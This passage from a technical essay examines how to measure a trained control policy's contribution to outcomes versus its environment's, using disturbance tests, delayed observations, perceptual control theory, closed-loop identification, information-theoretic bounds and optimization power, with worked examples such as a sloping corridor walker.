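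In the second case, the total and the environment's share also stop making sense as separate numbers, because the disturbance was a velocity and the remaining deviation is a position. The policy's score still makes sense because it compares the same variable at the same time in two runs.

After a large disturbance, a policy can also get a positive score while losing control of the system. Suppose the policy in the second row of the table cannot push harder than 0.7. Once the deviation exceeds 3.5, the environment pushes the system away faster than the policy can push it back. A deviation of 4 becomes 4.1 after one step with the policy responding and 4.8 with frozen actions, so the policy scores 0.23 bits even though the deviation grew. A positive score shows that the policy is helping, but the help may not be enough to bring the system back.

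### Keeping the policy and changing its surroundings

Freezing the policy's response reveals little about its contribution when the environment is already doing everything the policy would do. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint adds a robot to the valley and gives it the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone nudges the ball, it rolls down whether or not the robot reacts. The robot's contribution shows up when someone puts a barrier partway down the slope. Gravity then leaves the ball resting against the barrier, but a capable robot lifts it over.

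This test holds the policy fixed and changes the environment. It works best with a comparison policy alongside the trained one, since some changes make the task easier or harder for every policy. The table shows this test for the corridor, varying how often the slope overrides the walker's action and which way it pushes.

| Slope | Always right | Stay put | Random: left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
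| 0.2 toward the target | 100% | 100% | 88.4% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 toward the trap | 99.9% | 0% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 toward the trap | 50% | 0% | 0.4% |

On the original slope, the trained policy does no better than staying put, so results there don't show what the policy can do. It accounts for nearly every success when the floor is flat or slopes mildly the other way.

If the question is what caused one particular outcome in the original valley, the robot deserves no credit for lifting the ball over a barrier or up a reversed slope that wasn't there. This matters less to a buyer who wants to know whether the robot will cope in other valleys. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a policy may fail behind a barrier if its training never included one, even though it contributed a great deal in the valley where it was trained.

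A related test changes the policy slightly and checks whether the target set moves. Flint calls this *retargetability* and gives the example of flipping a sign in the robot's code so that the robot places the ball at the highest point instead of the lowest. The changed system must still converge reliably despite disturbances, because breaking the robot would also change where the ball ends up without giving the system a new target.

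In the simple loop, retargeting means aiming at a different point s, so that u = −k(x − s). The system then settles at

x = ks/(1 − a + k).

With a = 0.9 and k = 0.4, moving the aim by 1 moves the resting point by 0.8. With a weak response of k = 0.05, the resting point moves by only 0.33, because the environment mostly determines where the system rests.

What counts as a small change depends on how the policy is stored. The walker would still eventually reach cell 10 if any one entry in the corridor's table were changed. If a network encoded the same rule, flipping one sign in its last layer might send the walker to the trap. A policy may therefore be hard to retarget only because it stores its rule in many places.

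### Spoiling the observations

An investigator can also leave the policy and the environment unchanged and alter the observations the policy receives. They can delay these observations or replace them with ones from another run, which look realistic but are unrelated to the current state. Feedback can correct a disturbance only to the extent that the observations carry information about it, so a policy that performs equally well with the replaced observations is not using its observations to correct anything.

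Unlike with frozen actions, the policy still reacts here, but to the wrong events, which may do more harm than not reacting. As with Raffin and colleagues' sensor faults, a drop in performance shows that the policy uses an observation, but not that the task requires it.

A delay is more informative because it can be adjusted gradually. Suppose the policy in the simple loop acts on an old value of x. The table shows the factor by which each step eventually multiplies a deviation, ignoring the oscillations that the delay causes.

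| Observations | a = 0.9, k = 0.4 | a = 1.2, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step old | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Two steps old | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Frozen actions | 0.90 | 1.20 |

With current observations, the two systems behave identically. When observations are two steps old, the first still converges but the second diverges. Delaying observations therefore reveals an environment that needs constant correction, even if the investigator cannot replay actions.

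A system that performs well despite a delay may still depend on feedback. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, studied a simulated controller that stays stable if the delay is shorter than about one divided by its gain (how strongly it responds to an error). Below that limit, the delay hardly affects its performance. The investigator should therefore keep increasing the delay until performance drops or the observations are too old to be useful.

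### Finding out which variable the policy controls

So far the investigator has known which variable to disturb, but often it is unknown. A robot that reliably reaches a cup may be following the cup, the tray under it or a bright label. Perceptual control theory, a school of psychology that treats behavior as feedback control, developed a test for this situation. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, criticized psychologists who borrowed from control engineering for not describing control from the point of view of the behaving system. The theory holds that people and animals vary their actions to keep what they perceive near some intended value. *Control blindness* gives the example of someone in a shower who turns the hot water handle to keep the water at the right temperature. The temperature is the *controlled variable*, and the position of the handle changes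 as needed to maintain it.

*You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) explains the *test for the controlled variable* with the example of a beaver building a dam. The experimenter first guesses what the beaver is controlling, for example that it keeps the sound of running water quiet. The experimenter then applies a disturbance that should affect that variable, such as playing the sound of water through a loudspeaker. If the noise near the beaver rises as much as expected, the beaver isn't controlling it. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, the experimenter keeps the guess and tries further disturbances. Marken notes that nobody had run this test systematically on dam building, although observations suggest that beavers may control water noise among other things.

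The evidence for control is the gap between expected and observed variation. In a typical laboratory version, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a moving target. If the person did nothing, the vertical distance between the two would vary as much as the target does. The score is therefore the negative logarithm of

variance of the distance / variance of the target.

This resembles Bostock's measure, except that it uses a motionless mouse instead of replayed actions. In Kennaway's simulation, the controller held its variable steady enough that the standard deviation of the disturbance was 23.2 times that of the remaining error. A constant output would have let the whole disturbance through, so the controller's response contributed about 4.5 bits.

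If two candidate variables both remain steady, the experimenter needs a disturbance that affects only one of them. In one experiment with this tracking task, the target and the cursor moved up and down on separate vertical lines, and two people tracked the target with the lines at five different distances apart. They could have been controlling the vertical gap, which seems the obvious candidate, or the angle of an imaginary line from the cursor to the target. Moving the lines farther apart leaves the gap unchanged but changes the angle that corresponds to it.

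Both people tracked less accurately as the lines moved apart. A simulated tracker that controlled the angle showed the same decline and accounted for 99 percent of the variation in accuracy across distances, compared with 51 percent for one that controlled the gap. A version of the gap model with an adjustable blind spot at each distance could match the decline, but it predicted the detailed cursor movements less well. The equivalent for the robot would be to slide the cup across the tray without moving the tray.

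Controlled variables can also be abstract. Marken describes a task by Powers in which a computer kept replacing the name of a US president on a screen with that of the previous or next president. People could restore the intended name by moving a handle, but only if they remembered the order of the presidents. A test limited to positions and angles would have missed that they were controlling the name.

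Kennaway adds two conditions. The disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to handle, because one can observe control only while it is working. There must also be a visible physical reason to expect the disturbance to affect the variable, because a variable that doesn't respond may be under tight control or may have no connection to the disturbance. A connected variable may also stay put because it is nailed down. Kennaway rules out this case by requiring a controller to draw on a source of energy, and looks for something else that changes in the right way to oppose the disturbance.

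### What recorded runs hide

It would be cheaper to skip all these experiments and look for signs of correction in records of ordinary runs. Unfortunately, the better a policy corrects, the fewer signs it leaves. Kennaway's controller shows why. Let D be a slowly varying disturbance, O the controller's output and P the variable it is trying to hold at zero, with

P = O + D,

rate of change of O = −100P.

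The disturbance (D) affects P, P affects the output (O), and O affects P. D and O are not directly connected. Kennaway simulated this system for 1,000 seconds and calculated the correlations between the variables.

| Pair | Direct causal connection? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Controlled variable and output | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
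| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

Random chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.05 here, so the first two are indistinguishable from zero. The correlations are nearly the reverse of the causal connections. The first is small because the controller cancels the disturbance. The second is small for a mathematical reason: P is proportional to the rate of change of O, and over a run from time 0 to time T,

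average of O × (rate of change of O) = (O(T)² − O(0)²)/(2T).

If O stays within bounds, this approaches zero as the run gets longer, whatever the disturbance does.

If someone pushes a ball in a bowl with a slowly varying force, the ball's position and the restoring pull of gravity are both proportional to that force, so all three correlate strongly. An analyst looking for correlations would find a clear response in this passive system and no link between input and output in the active one.

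Human tracking data show the same pattern. Marken reports that when Powers asked people to hold a cursor on a fixed target against an invisible disturbance, their handle movements correlated at about −0.99 with the disturbance and close to zero with the cursor, the only thing they could see. When Marken repeated the same disturbance on two trials, people made nearly the same handle movements both times, but the cursor's movements on the two trials were not highly correlated. Marken takes this to mean that the cursor did not cause the handle movements. Kennaway's model supports a weaker conclusion, since its output responds only to the error in P and still shows no correlation with it. The small remaining error drives the response, even though it looks like noise.

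Measuring the disturbance may help little if part of it stays hidden. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the analyst can measure all of the disturbance except a part that accounts for a tenth of its variance. If the measurements were complete, the sum of output and disturbance would match P perfectly. Leaving out the hidden part lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.13, because that part is much larger than the variation the controller leaves in P.

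The strong correlation between disturbance and output can also mislead, because someone who measures how strongly a policy reacts to disturbances may be measuring a property of the environment. Suppose the controlled variable is P = gO + D, where O is the output, D is the disturbance and g is the strength of the output's effect. Good control then requires O to be approximately −D/g, a formula that doesn't include the controller's own settings. Marken gives the example of a cyclist who brakes harder when the road is wet and seems to have become more responsive, although only the road has changed.

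With a trained policy, an investigator has one advantage over a psychologist: they can copy the policy and see what it does with any observation. What they don't know is how the environment would have behaved under other actions. Engineers face the same difficulty when they want to model a factory process without switching off its controller, often for safety reasons. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, use a simple example to show that recorded data may not contain the answer. In the notation used above, with b for the strength of the action's effect,

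x′ = ax + bu + noise and u = −kx.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x′ = (a − bk)x + noise. We can estimate a − bk from the data, but many pairs of a and b give the same value. If k is 0.4 and the recorded deviations halve at each step, all of the environments in the following table fit equally well.

| a | b | Environment's bits per step | Policy's bits per step | Factor per step if k were 0.2 |
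|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 1.75 | −0.26 | 1.26 | 0.85 |

The policy's actions have no effect in the first environment, while in the last they keep the system from diverging. An engineer can't distinguish these cases from ordinary data, however much there is, and Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing k doesn't help. They also show that the engineer can't tell from the data afterward whether such an ambiguity exists without already knowing something about the structure of the process. Worse, some common statistical methods return the inverse of the controller's rule as if it described the process.

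One remedy is to run the system for a while with k = 0.2. The last column shows that this gives a different result for each environment, and two equations are enough to find both a and b. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that alternating between two suitably different controllers is sufficient for any linear process with one input and one output. Adding a varied outside signal to the controller's actions also works. Noise inside the controller works too, so a policy that chooses its actions partly at random provides some of the necessary variation. Evaluators often turn this randomness off and so lose information about the environment.

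These experiments need not endanger the process. When Gustavsson and colleagues limited how much the output could vary, experiments with the controller running were no less accurate than those without it. They recommend controlling the process as tightly as possible and then adding random variation until the output varies as much as the limit allows.

### Running the test, and ways to misread it

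An investigator who wants to know what a policy corrects could proceed as follows.

1. Choose a disturbance with a known physical effect. It should be small enough for the policy to handle and should leave the system inside the basin.
2. Record the actions from several undisturbed runs. In the corridor, a run that starts in cell 5 has only five actions, but a walker pushed back two cells needs seven. If the recording runs out, the walker waits for the slope and appears to have suffered from a lack of feedback, although the policy would only have repeated "right".
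3. Replay the recorded actions without any disturbance. If the system already drifts off course, ordinary noise is responsible. A simulator can remove it by repeating the same random events, while a physical robot needs many repetitions.
4. Apply the disturbance with the policy responding and with its response frozen, and compare the remaining deviations at several later times.
5. Repeat with other variables, sizes and directions, then with delayed observations and changed surroundings.

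Deviation should be measured from the target set, not from the undisturbed run. A walking robot that recovers from a shove may stay half a step behind where it would have been, even though its gait is as good as before. A robot that picks up a different but equally suitable cup has also reached the target set.

The most serious misreading is to conclude from a score of zero that the policy contributes nothing. A policy that follows a fixed schedule takes the same actions with or without a disturbance, so freezing its response changes nothing and it scores zero. Yet such a policy can cause all of the convergence, as the wave did for Zhang's soft robots. Replacing the whole policy reveals this contribution, so the investigator should run that comparison too.

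The test also misses errors that the policy prevents. A driver who slows down before an icy bend may never skid, so counting corrected skids would make a more reckless driver look better. To detect the careful driver's contribution, the investigator would have to introduce the ice itself as the disturbance, early enough for the driver to see it.

A low score can mean that another controller is making the corrections. If a robot's joint controllers absorb a small shove, freezing the network makes little difference, and a harder shove may be needed to show what the network adds. A high score doesn't show that the policy was necessary. In the loop with a = 0.9 and k = 0.4, the policy provides 85 percent of the correction at each step, but the system would have reached the same place without it. If there is no deadline, the policy changes only how soon the system arrives.

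## Measuring the controller's and the world's shares with information theory

The previous tests used bits to compare how far a system strayed with the policy responding and with its response frozen. Several groups have also used bits to measure uncertainty, in order to divide behavior between a controller and the world it acts on. Many of their measures need only a record of states and actions. Kennaway's simulated controller showed how a controller's work can be hidden in such records, and a similar problem arises with these measures.

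### How much feedback can add

The *entropy* of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is. If each value x has probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A walker who is equally likely to be in any of the corridor's nine inner cells has log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The *mutual information* between X and another variable C is how much learning C reduces uncertainty about X on average,

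I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known.

Controllers usually turn a wide range of starting states into a narrow range of final ones, which lowers entropy. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on how much feedback can add to this. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts and X′ its state afterward, and let C be the controller's own state, which determines its action. ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy with feedback, H(X) − H(X′), and ΔH_open is the largest reduction that a controller could achieve without any information about the state. Then

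ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Each bit of information about the state therefore lets a controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a proof that treats a feedback controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Suppose the controller has made its observation and ended up in state c. It now applies one fixed action to all the states that are compatible with c, just as an open-loop controller would if it started from that narrower range. It can't remove more than ΔH_open by doing so. Averaging over all values of c gives

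H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.

Someone who doesn't know C is at least as uncertain about X′ as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Putting these together,

ΔH_closed = H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open = I(X;C) + ΔH_open.

The proof requires ΔH_open to be the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. For example, suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. One action moves the ball from box 2 to box 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. The other moves it from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Without information about the ball's location, either action removes only half a bit. A controller that knows whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two has 1 bit of information and can always get the ball into box 1, which removes 2 bits. This is more than the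 sum of that half bit and the controller's 1 bit of information. The bound still holds because the first action removes a full bit when the ball is equally likely to start in box 1 or box 2, so ΔH_open is 1 bit.

Touchette and Lloyd's main example has only two states. Imagine a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can either flip its switch or leave it alone. Neither action reduces the uncertainty if the controller can't see the lamp, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller with a perfect reading has 1 bit of information. It flips the switch only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off, and the full bit of uncertainty disappears. If the reading is wrong 10 percent of the time, the lamp ends up on 10 percent of the time. The remaining entropy is

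−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits,

so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, exactly the amount of information in its reading. A button that turned the lamp off whatever its state would remove the whole bit without any information.

ΔH_open can also be negative. In the earlier feedback loop with a = 1.2, each step stretches every deviation by a factor of 1.2. A fixed push shifts all possible positions equally without reducing the stretching, so uncertainty grows by log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits, per step. The policy needs at least that much new information at every step to keep uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd tested a similar prediction on the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic sequences. At one of their settings, each step stretches small differences by a factor of about 1.5, so holding the system within an interval requires a sensor at least 1.5 times as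 fine as that interval. Their simulated controllers never beat this limit. They came close to it with a sensor that rounded its readings, but fell well short with one that added random noise.

A controller may fall short because it wastes information. Suppose a sensor reading is the state plus noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. The reading then contains half a bit of information about the state. If the controller subtracts the full reading from the state, the state is as uncertain afterward as before. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance halves, which reduces the uncertainty by half a bit and so uses all the information in the reading.

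### Why the bound does not divide the credit

ΔH_open can include the policy's work as well as the environment's, so ΔH_open and I(X;C) don't measure their separate shares. Suppose a whole run in the corridor counts as one action, and the walker is equally likely to start in any of the nine inner cells. On a flat floor, if the walker stays put, all 3.17 bits of uncertainty about its position remain. If it always goes right, it ends in cell 10 every time, which removes all the uncertainty. Always going right uses no information about the walker's position, so it counts as open-loop control. ΔH_open is therefore 3.17 bits, although the environment by itself removes no uncertainty.

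The trained policy's I(X;C) is zero for the same reason, yet on a flat floor the target is always reached with this policy and never without it. I(X;C) measures how much information the controller has about the state, and a policy can greatly affect the outcome without having any.

Entropy also ignores which state the system ends up in. If the lamp's sensor is wrong every time, its reading still contains 1 bit of information, and the lamp reliably ends up on instead of off. In the sloping corridor, a walker that starts in cell 5 and always chooses left almost always ends in the trap, so only 0.01 bits of uncertainty remain about where the run will end. Stepping left or right at random leaves 0.52 bits, although it reaches the target in 88.4 percent of runs, compared with 0.1 percent for always choosing left. Touchette and Lloyd describe lowering entropy as necessary but not sufficient for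 control, and mention that a designer could instead minimize the distance between the distribution of final states and a chosen target distribution.

### Comparing the world's influence with the action's

Other researchers have tried to measure the world's contribution directly. Much of this work belongs to the study of *morphological computation*, the idea that a body's shape and materials can do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. McGeer's walking machine is the standard example. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, explain why the information a controller gathers is a poor guide to what the body does. An industrial robot may repeat a programmed movement without sensing anything, yet its body contributes little because it is built to suppress every movement that the program didn't command.

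Zahedi and Ay count the body as part of the world. Let W be the current state of the body and its surroundings, A the action, and W′ the next state. Their measure of the world's share is

I(W′;W|A) = H(W′|A) − H(W′|W,A),

which is how much the current state helps to predict the next one when the action is already known. The matching term for the action is

I(W′;A|W) = H(W′|W) − H(W′|W,A),

which is how much the action helps when the current state is already known. Zahedi and Ay use this term in reverse, so that a small effect of the action counts as a large contribution from the world. They scale both results so that 0 means the world contributed nothing and 1 is the maximum.

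The action's term has a serious weakness because it is zero whenever the policy and its sensors are deterministic, however much the action changes what happens next. In that case, the current state W determines the action A, so A adds no information once W is known, and H(W′|W,A) equals H(W′|W).

In the corridor, the action's term is zero for the trained policy and 0.61 bits for a policy that steps left or right at random. The random policy scores higher because the term measures the effect of variation in the actions, and the trained policy's actions never vary. For the same reason, I(W′;W|A) attributes everything in the trained policy's runs to the world, even on a flat floor, where the walker would not move without the policy.

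In other deterministic systems, the two measures contradict each other. Zahedi and Ay give the example of a vehicle imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which wires connect two light sensors directly to two motors, so the vehicle turns toward or away from a light. The world's contribution is 1 by the action-based measure and 0 by the world-based one. Zahedi and Ay think either answer can be right, depending on whether the wires count as the policy or as part of the body.

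They saw the same conflict in a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep turning at a steady speed, using versions of the measures that replace the state of the world with sensor readings. When the controller tolerated large errors, it stopped acting after about two seconds and inertia kept the pendulum turning. The action-based measure of the world's contribution was then close to 1, and the world-based measure was 0.54. When the controller corrected every error at every step, the world-based measure dropped to nearly zero, as Zahedi and Ay had expected, but the action-based measure stayed close to 1.

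### Separating unique from joint information

Even the world's term can be misleading when the world's effect depends on the action. The heater with two switches from earlier is an extreme case. Let W be the position of one switch, A the position of the other, and W′ whether the heater is on, with each switch equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help us predict whether the heater is on, but knowing both lets us predict it with certainty. I(W′;W|A) is therefore a full bit, although the effect of W always depends on A.

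Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, address this by splitting the total information that W and A provide about W′ into four parts:

- *shared* information, which either variable provides alone
- information *unique* to the world
- information *unique* to the action
- *synergistic* information, which is available only from both together

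The earlier measure, I(W′;W|A), is the sum of the world's unique information and the synergistic information. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh propose keeping only the unique part. For the heater, the unique part is zero and the full one bit is synergistic.

In simulations with binary variables where the world and the action had a strong joint effect, I(W′;W|A) stayed high even when the action influenced the next state more than the world did. The unique information was high only when the world's own influence was stronger, as intended.

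The split doesn't solve the problem of deterministic policies. When the action in Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh's model copies the state of the world, all the information is shared and none is unique to either side. There is also no standard way to calculate the four parts. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh use one of several competing definitions, in which the world's unique information is the smallest value of I(W′;W|A) that is consistent with how W′ varies with W and with A separately. They also note that the total they divide measures correlation, not causation.

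### Muscles, motors and springs

In *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015) applied the world's term to more realistic movement. They simulated a body hopping straight up and down on one leg. In one version a realistic, nonlinear model of muscle fibers powered the leg, in another a simplified linear muscle, and in the third an electric motor that followed the nonlinear muscle's recorded movement. They tuned all three to hop to the same height.

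I(W′;W|A) was 7.22 bits for the nonlinear muscle, 4.98 for the linear one and 4.96 for the motor. The motor copied the nonlinear muscle's trajectory, so the difference between those two comes from how they produced the movement rather than from the movement itself.

Values for individual moments show when the difference arises. During most of the flight phase, all three models have the same value because only gravity acts on a body in the air. With the motor and the linear muscle, the value drops when the foot lands and stays lower while it is on the ground. With the nonlinear muscle, it also drops at first, but then rises to its highest level of the hop when the muscle is most contracted.

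The flight phase also shows a limitation of measuring one step at a time. The height of a hop depends on how hard the leg pushed before takeoff, but once the body is in the air, its current position and speed already reflect that push. The measure therefore attributes the rest of the flight to the world.

The bits also can't be read as fractions of the work. In a deterministic model, H(W′|W,A) is zero, so the measure reduces to H(W′|A), the uncertainty about the next state when only the action is known. This uncertainty is large when the same command is followed by many different states. Either a muscle that reacts usefully by itself or a controller that sends one constant command, as in the corridor, could produce this pattern.

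Haeufle, Wochner and colleagues (2020), in *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load*, ask how little information a controller can use before the movement fails. They restrict each control signal to a few possible values and let it change only a few times per run. They then search for the coarsest signals that still work. If signal i has nᵢ possible values and mᵢ updates, the search minimizes

Σ mᵢ log₂ nᵢ.

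Zhang's soft-robot study limited the controller's form and measured how much success remained. Haeufle and colleagues instead require success and measure how much information the controller still needs, which they call *control effort*.

One task was to point at a target with a simulated two-joint arm, using controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The hand had to end within 2.5 centimeters of the target and nearly stop there. The other task was to walk at a set speed without falling. In the versions with muscles, the team coarsened either the commands to the muscles or the signals from the sensors. In the versions with motors, they coarsened the commands. The table shows the lowest information rate, in bits per second, at which the controllers could still do each task.

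| Task | Muscles, commands | Muscles, sensors | Motors, commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 67.5 | 222.5 | 310.3 |
| Walking | 1,490 | 1,290 | 3,280 |

Both tasks needed less information with muscles than with motors. The difference depends on where in the loop the information is measured, since the pointing arm needed more than three times as much at its sensors as at its muscles. It also depends on the controller. The second-best setting the team found for the walking motors' controller needed 6,460 bits per second, so a better controller might need less than any value in the table.

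Real controllers use far more information than the minimum. Haeufle and colleagues estimate that MABEL, a two-legged robot with springs in its drive, processes about 64,000 bits per second. A low control effort therefore shows that a body can be controlled simply, but not what any particular policy contributes. The policy of always going right in the corridor takes zero bits, since a signal with only one possible value contains no information, but the walker still depends completely on that policy when the floor is flat.

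Some researchers have looked for a similar benefit in compliance, the tendency of a soft or springy part to give under load. *Softness is Something You also Need! Why Compliance Helps Control* (Bonsignorio, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) compares a rigid model of a passive walker with one that has a springy ankle. With the same energy budget, the leg could reach exactly the same combinations of angle and speed in both models, but the springy model's states clustered more around slow, upright motion. The average energy in the leg's motion was 0.50 of the budget in the rigid model and 0.33 in the springy one. A measure of how widely the states spread was also lower in the springy model, at 9.865 compared with 11.935.

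This is weaker evidence for soft ankles than it may appear. Bonsignorio and colleagues got these figures by sampling states at random from everything the energy budget allows, not by simulating steps, and the averages follow from the number of variables. The rigid model has two, which leaves the leg with half the budget on average. The springy model has four, two of them in the ankle, which leaves the leg with a third. The spring's stiffness does not affect these averages, so a weight wobbling on a spring elsewhere on the body would lower the leg's average just as much without helping the machine walk. Bonsignorio and colleagues also say that their complexity measure does not directly measure a controller's memory, computing time or energy use, and they leave the link to future work.

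### Objections to measuring shares in bits

As the wobbling weight illustrates, a body can in general have a lot of predictable motion that contributes nothing to the task. If someone bolts a spinning flywheel to a robot, the wheel's next position follows from its present one whatever the controller does, so I(W′;W|A) rises even if the wheel is useless. A robot that topples over may also score highly, because gravity determines most of the fall.

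Zahedi and Ay accept that their measures don't capture the quality of a behavior. They suggest using the measures alongside a measure of success, and describe experiments in which a six-legged robot's reward is the distance it travels multiplied by the world's share. An investigator could also leave the flywheel out of W, but that requires knowing in advance which parts of the body matter. Control effort avoids this difficulty because it counts only signals that still produce a successful movement.

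The results also depend on how finely the investigator divides continuous quantities into bins. Suppose a ball lies still and is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-meter shelf. Its current position predicts its next position perfectly, so I(W′;W|A) is the logarithm of the number of bins, which is 3.3 bits with ten bins and 6.6 with a hundred. Dividing by the largest possible value, as Zahedi and Ay do, gives 1 in both cases. But if the ball is always on the left half of the shelf, the scaled value still changes, from 0.70 with ten bins to 0.85 with a hundred.

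Binning visibly affected the hopping results. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues also calculated a second measure of the world's contribution, I(W′;W) − I(A;S), where S is the sensor reading. In an exactly deterministic system, this measure can't exceed I(W′;W|A), but it did in all three models, with values of 7.31, 5.15 and 4.99 bits. They attribute this kind of mismatch to randomness introduced by the bins.

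They defend their method by noting that they divided every variable into 300 bins over the same range for all three models, which makes comparisons between the models more reliable than any single value. They found the results most stable with more than 100 bins, and advise adding bins until the values stop changing much. Even stable values call for some caution, because values from a finite recording level off anyway once every recorded state has its own bin.

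A more fundamental objection is that a body can help without computing. In *Informational Embodiment* (2024), Pitti and colleagues argue that ideas such as entropy, resolution and redundancy can provide a theory of how bodies work and how to design robots. In *The body is not there to compute* (2025), Hoffmann replies that McGeer's machine is "pure physics walking". He argues that its builder didn't design it to compute, so it doesn't compute unless everything does. He prefers to say that a good body makes control easier, and recalls that Inman Harvey suggested the name "morphological non-computation".

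Part of this dispute is about the word "computation." Zahedi and Ay concede that a purely mechanical system doesn't calculate in the ordinary sense. They set out to measure how much the body and environment contribute to behavior, and their formulas would be the same if they dropped the word.

Hoffmann's other criticisms would still apply. A body, a controller and their surroundings interact continuously and on several time scales at once, and Hoffmann argues that measures such as entropy reduce this interaction to a series of discrete states. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025), which Hoffmann co-wrote, attributes behavior to that whole interaction rather than to the controller, which makes any division into shares look artificial. Hoffmann also thinks it would be a mistake to design movement by maximizing entropy, because that minimizes redundancy, and having several ways to do the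 same thing helps animals cope with the unexpected. Hoffmann does expect the approach to be useful for perception, where reducing redundancy in sensory input makes more sense.

Hoffmann's test for information theory is whether it could explain how a passive walker works or help design one. McGeer's equations already explain why the gait settles and how quickly errors shrink. Bonsignorio and colleagues compare ankles for the same kind of machine, but their comparison doesn't pass the test, because randomly sampled states can't show whether one step corrects the errors of the last.

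Hoffmann recommends measuring task performance directly and using reinforcement learning to find controllers that exploit the body. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. It calls measuring the body's contribution an open challenge, proposes fitting a curve to a controller's progress as it learns to use a given body, and estimates the best performance that the body allows. These quantities are easier to relate to a task than bits, but they describe how well a body supports learning, not how much of a finished robot's success comes from its body and how much from its policy.

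## Turning comparisons into an amount of credit

In the sloping corridor, the trained policy always reaches the target, while a policy that steps left or right at random reaches it in 88.4 percent of runs. Turning these two numbers into an amount of credit requires a scale for the gap between them. Crediting the slope as well requires a rule for dividing the result between the policy and the slope.

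### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed scoring an outcome in bits. The investigator ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction at least as good as the one that happened, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good.

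Simply counting outcomes can give absurd results. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list on which the best outcome is that the laws of physics hold, followed by a vast number of ways in which they might break. Anything that obeys physics would then get a very high score. Yudkowsky had already allowed for weighting outcomes by how probable they would be without optimization. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, restate the measure with the *default distribution* mentioned earlier, which in an evaluation comes from the comparison policy. The *optimization power* of an outcome x is then

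OP(x) = −log₂(default probability of an outcome at least as good as x).

A policy's optimization power is the average of OP(x) over the outcomes it produces. The corridor has only two outcomes, and reaching the target is the better one. The trained policy always reaches it, so its optimization power is −log₂ of the comparison policy's success rate.

| Corridor | Comparison policy | Its success rate | Trained policy's optimization power |
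|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, no deadline | Stay put | 100% | 0 bits |
| Slope, no deadline | Random: left or right | 88.4% | 0.18 bits |
| Slope, no deadline | Always left | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| Slope, ten steps | Random: left or right | 26.1% | 1.9 bits |
| Slope, ten steps | Stay put | 3.3% | 4.9 bits |
| Flat, no deadline | Random: left or right | 50% | 1 bit |
| Flat, no deadline | Stay put | 0% | Infinite |

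The trained policy takes the same five steps to the right in every row. The score changes because the default changes.

Experiments alone can't establish an infinite score. If the comparison policy fails 100 times in a row, its success rate could still be 3 percent, so the runs only justify giving a trained policy that always succeeds at least about 5 bits of credit. Claiming more would require further runs or a proof that the comparison policy can't succeed.

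The number of bits doesn't show how sophisticated a policy is. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compared two puzzles. One is to find the number that gives a required sum when added to another number. The other is to find values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true, which can be extremely hard. The puzzles can be chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and a pocket calculator then earns as many bits on the first as a powerful reasoning system earns on the second. The post itself notes that one solution may be thousands of bits harder to find than another but only slightly better.

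The number of bits also doesn't measure the probability that an optimizer was at work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

### Where the default comes from

The commenter who called finding the default "the entire problem" also worried that such a measure depends on what the observer knows. Someone who understands a robot perfectly isn't surprised when it tidies a room, so the robot's optimization power might seem to be zero.

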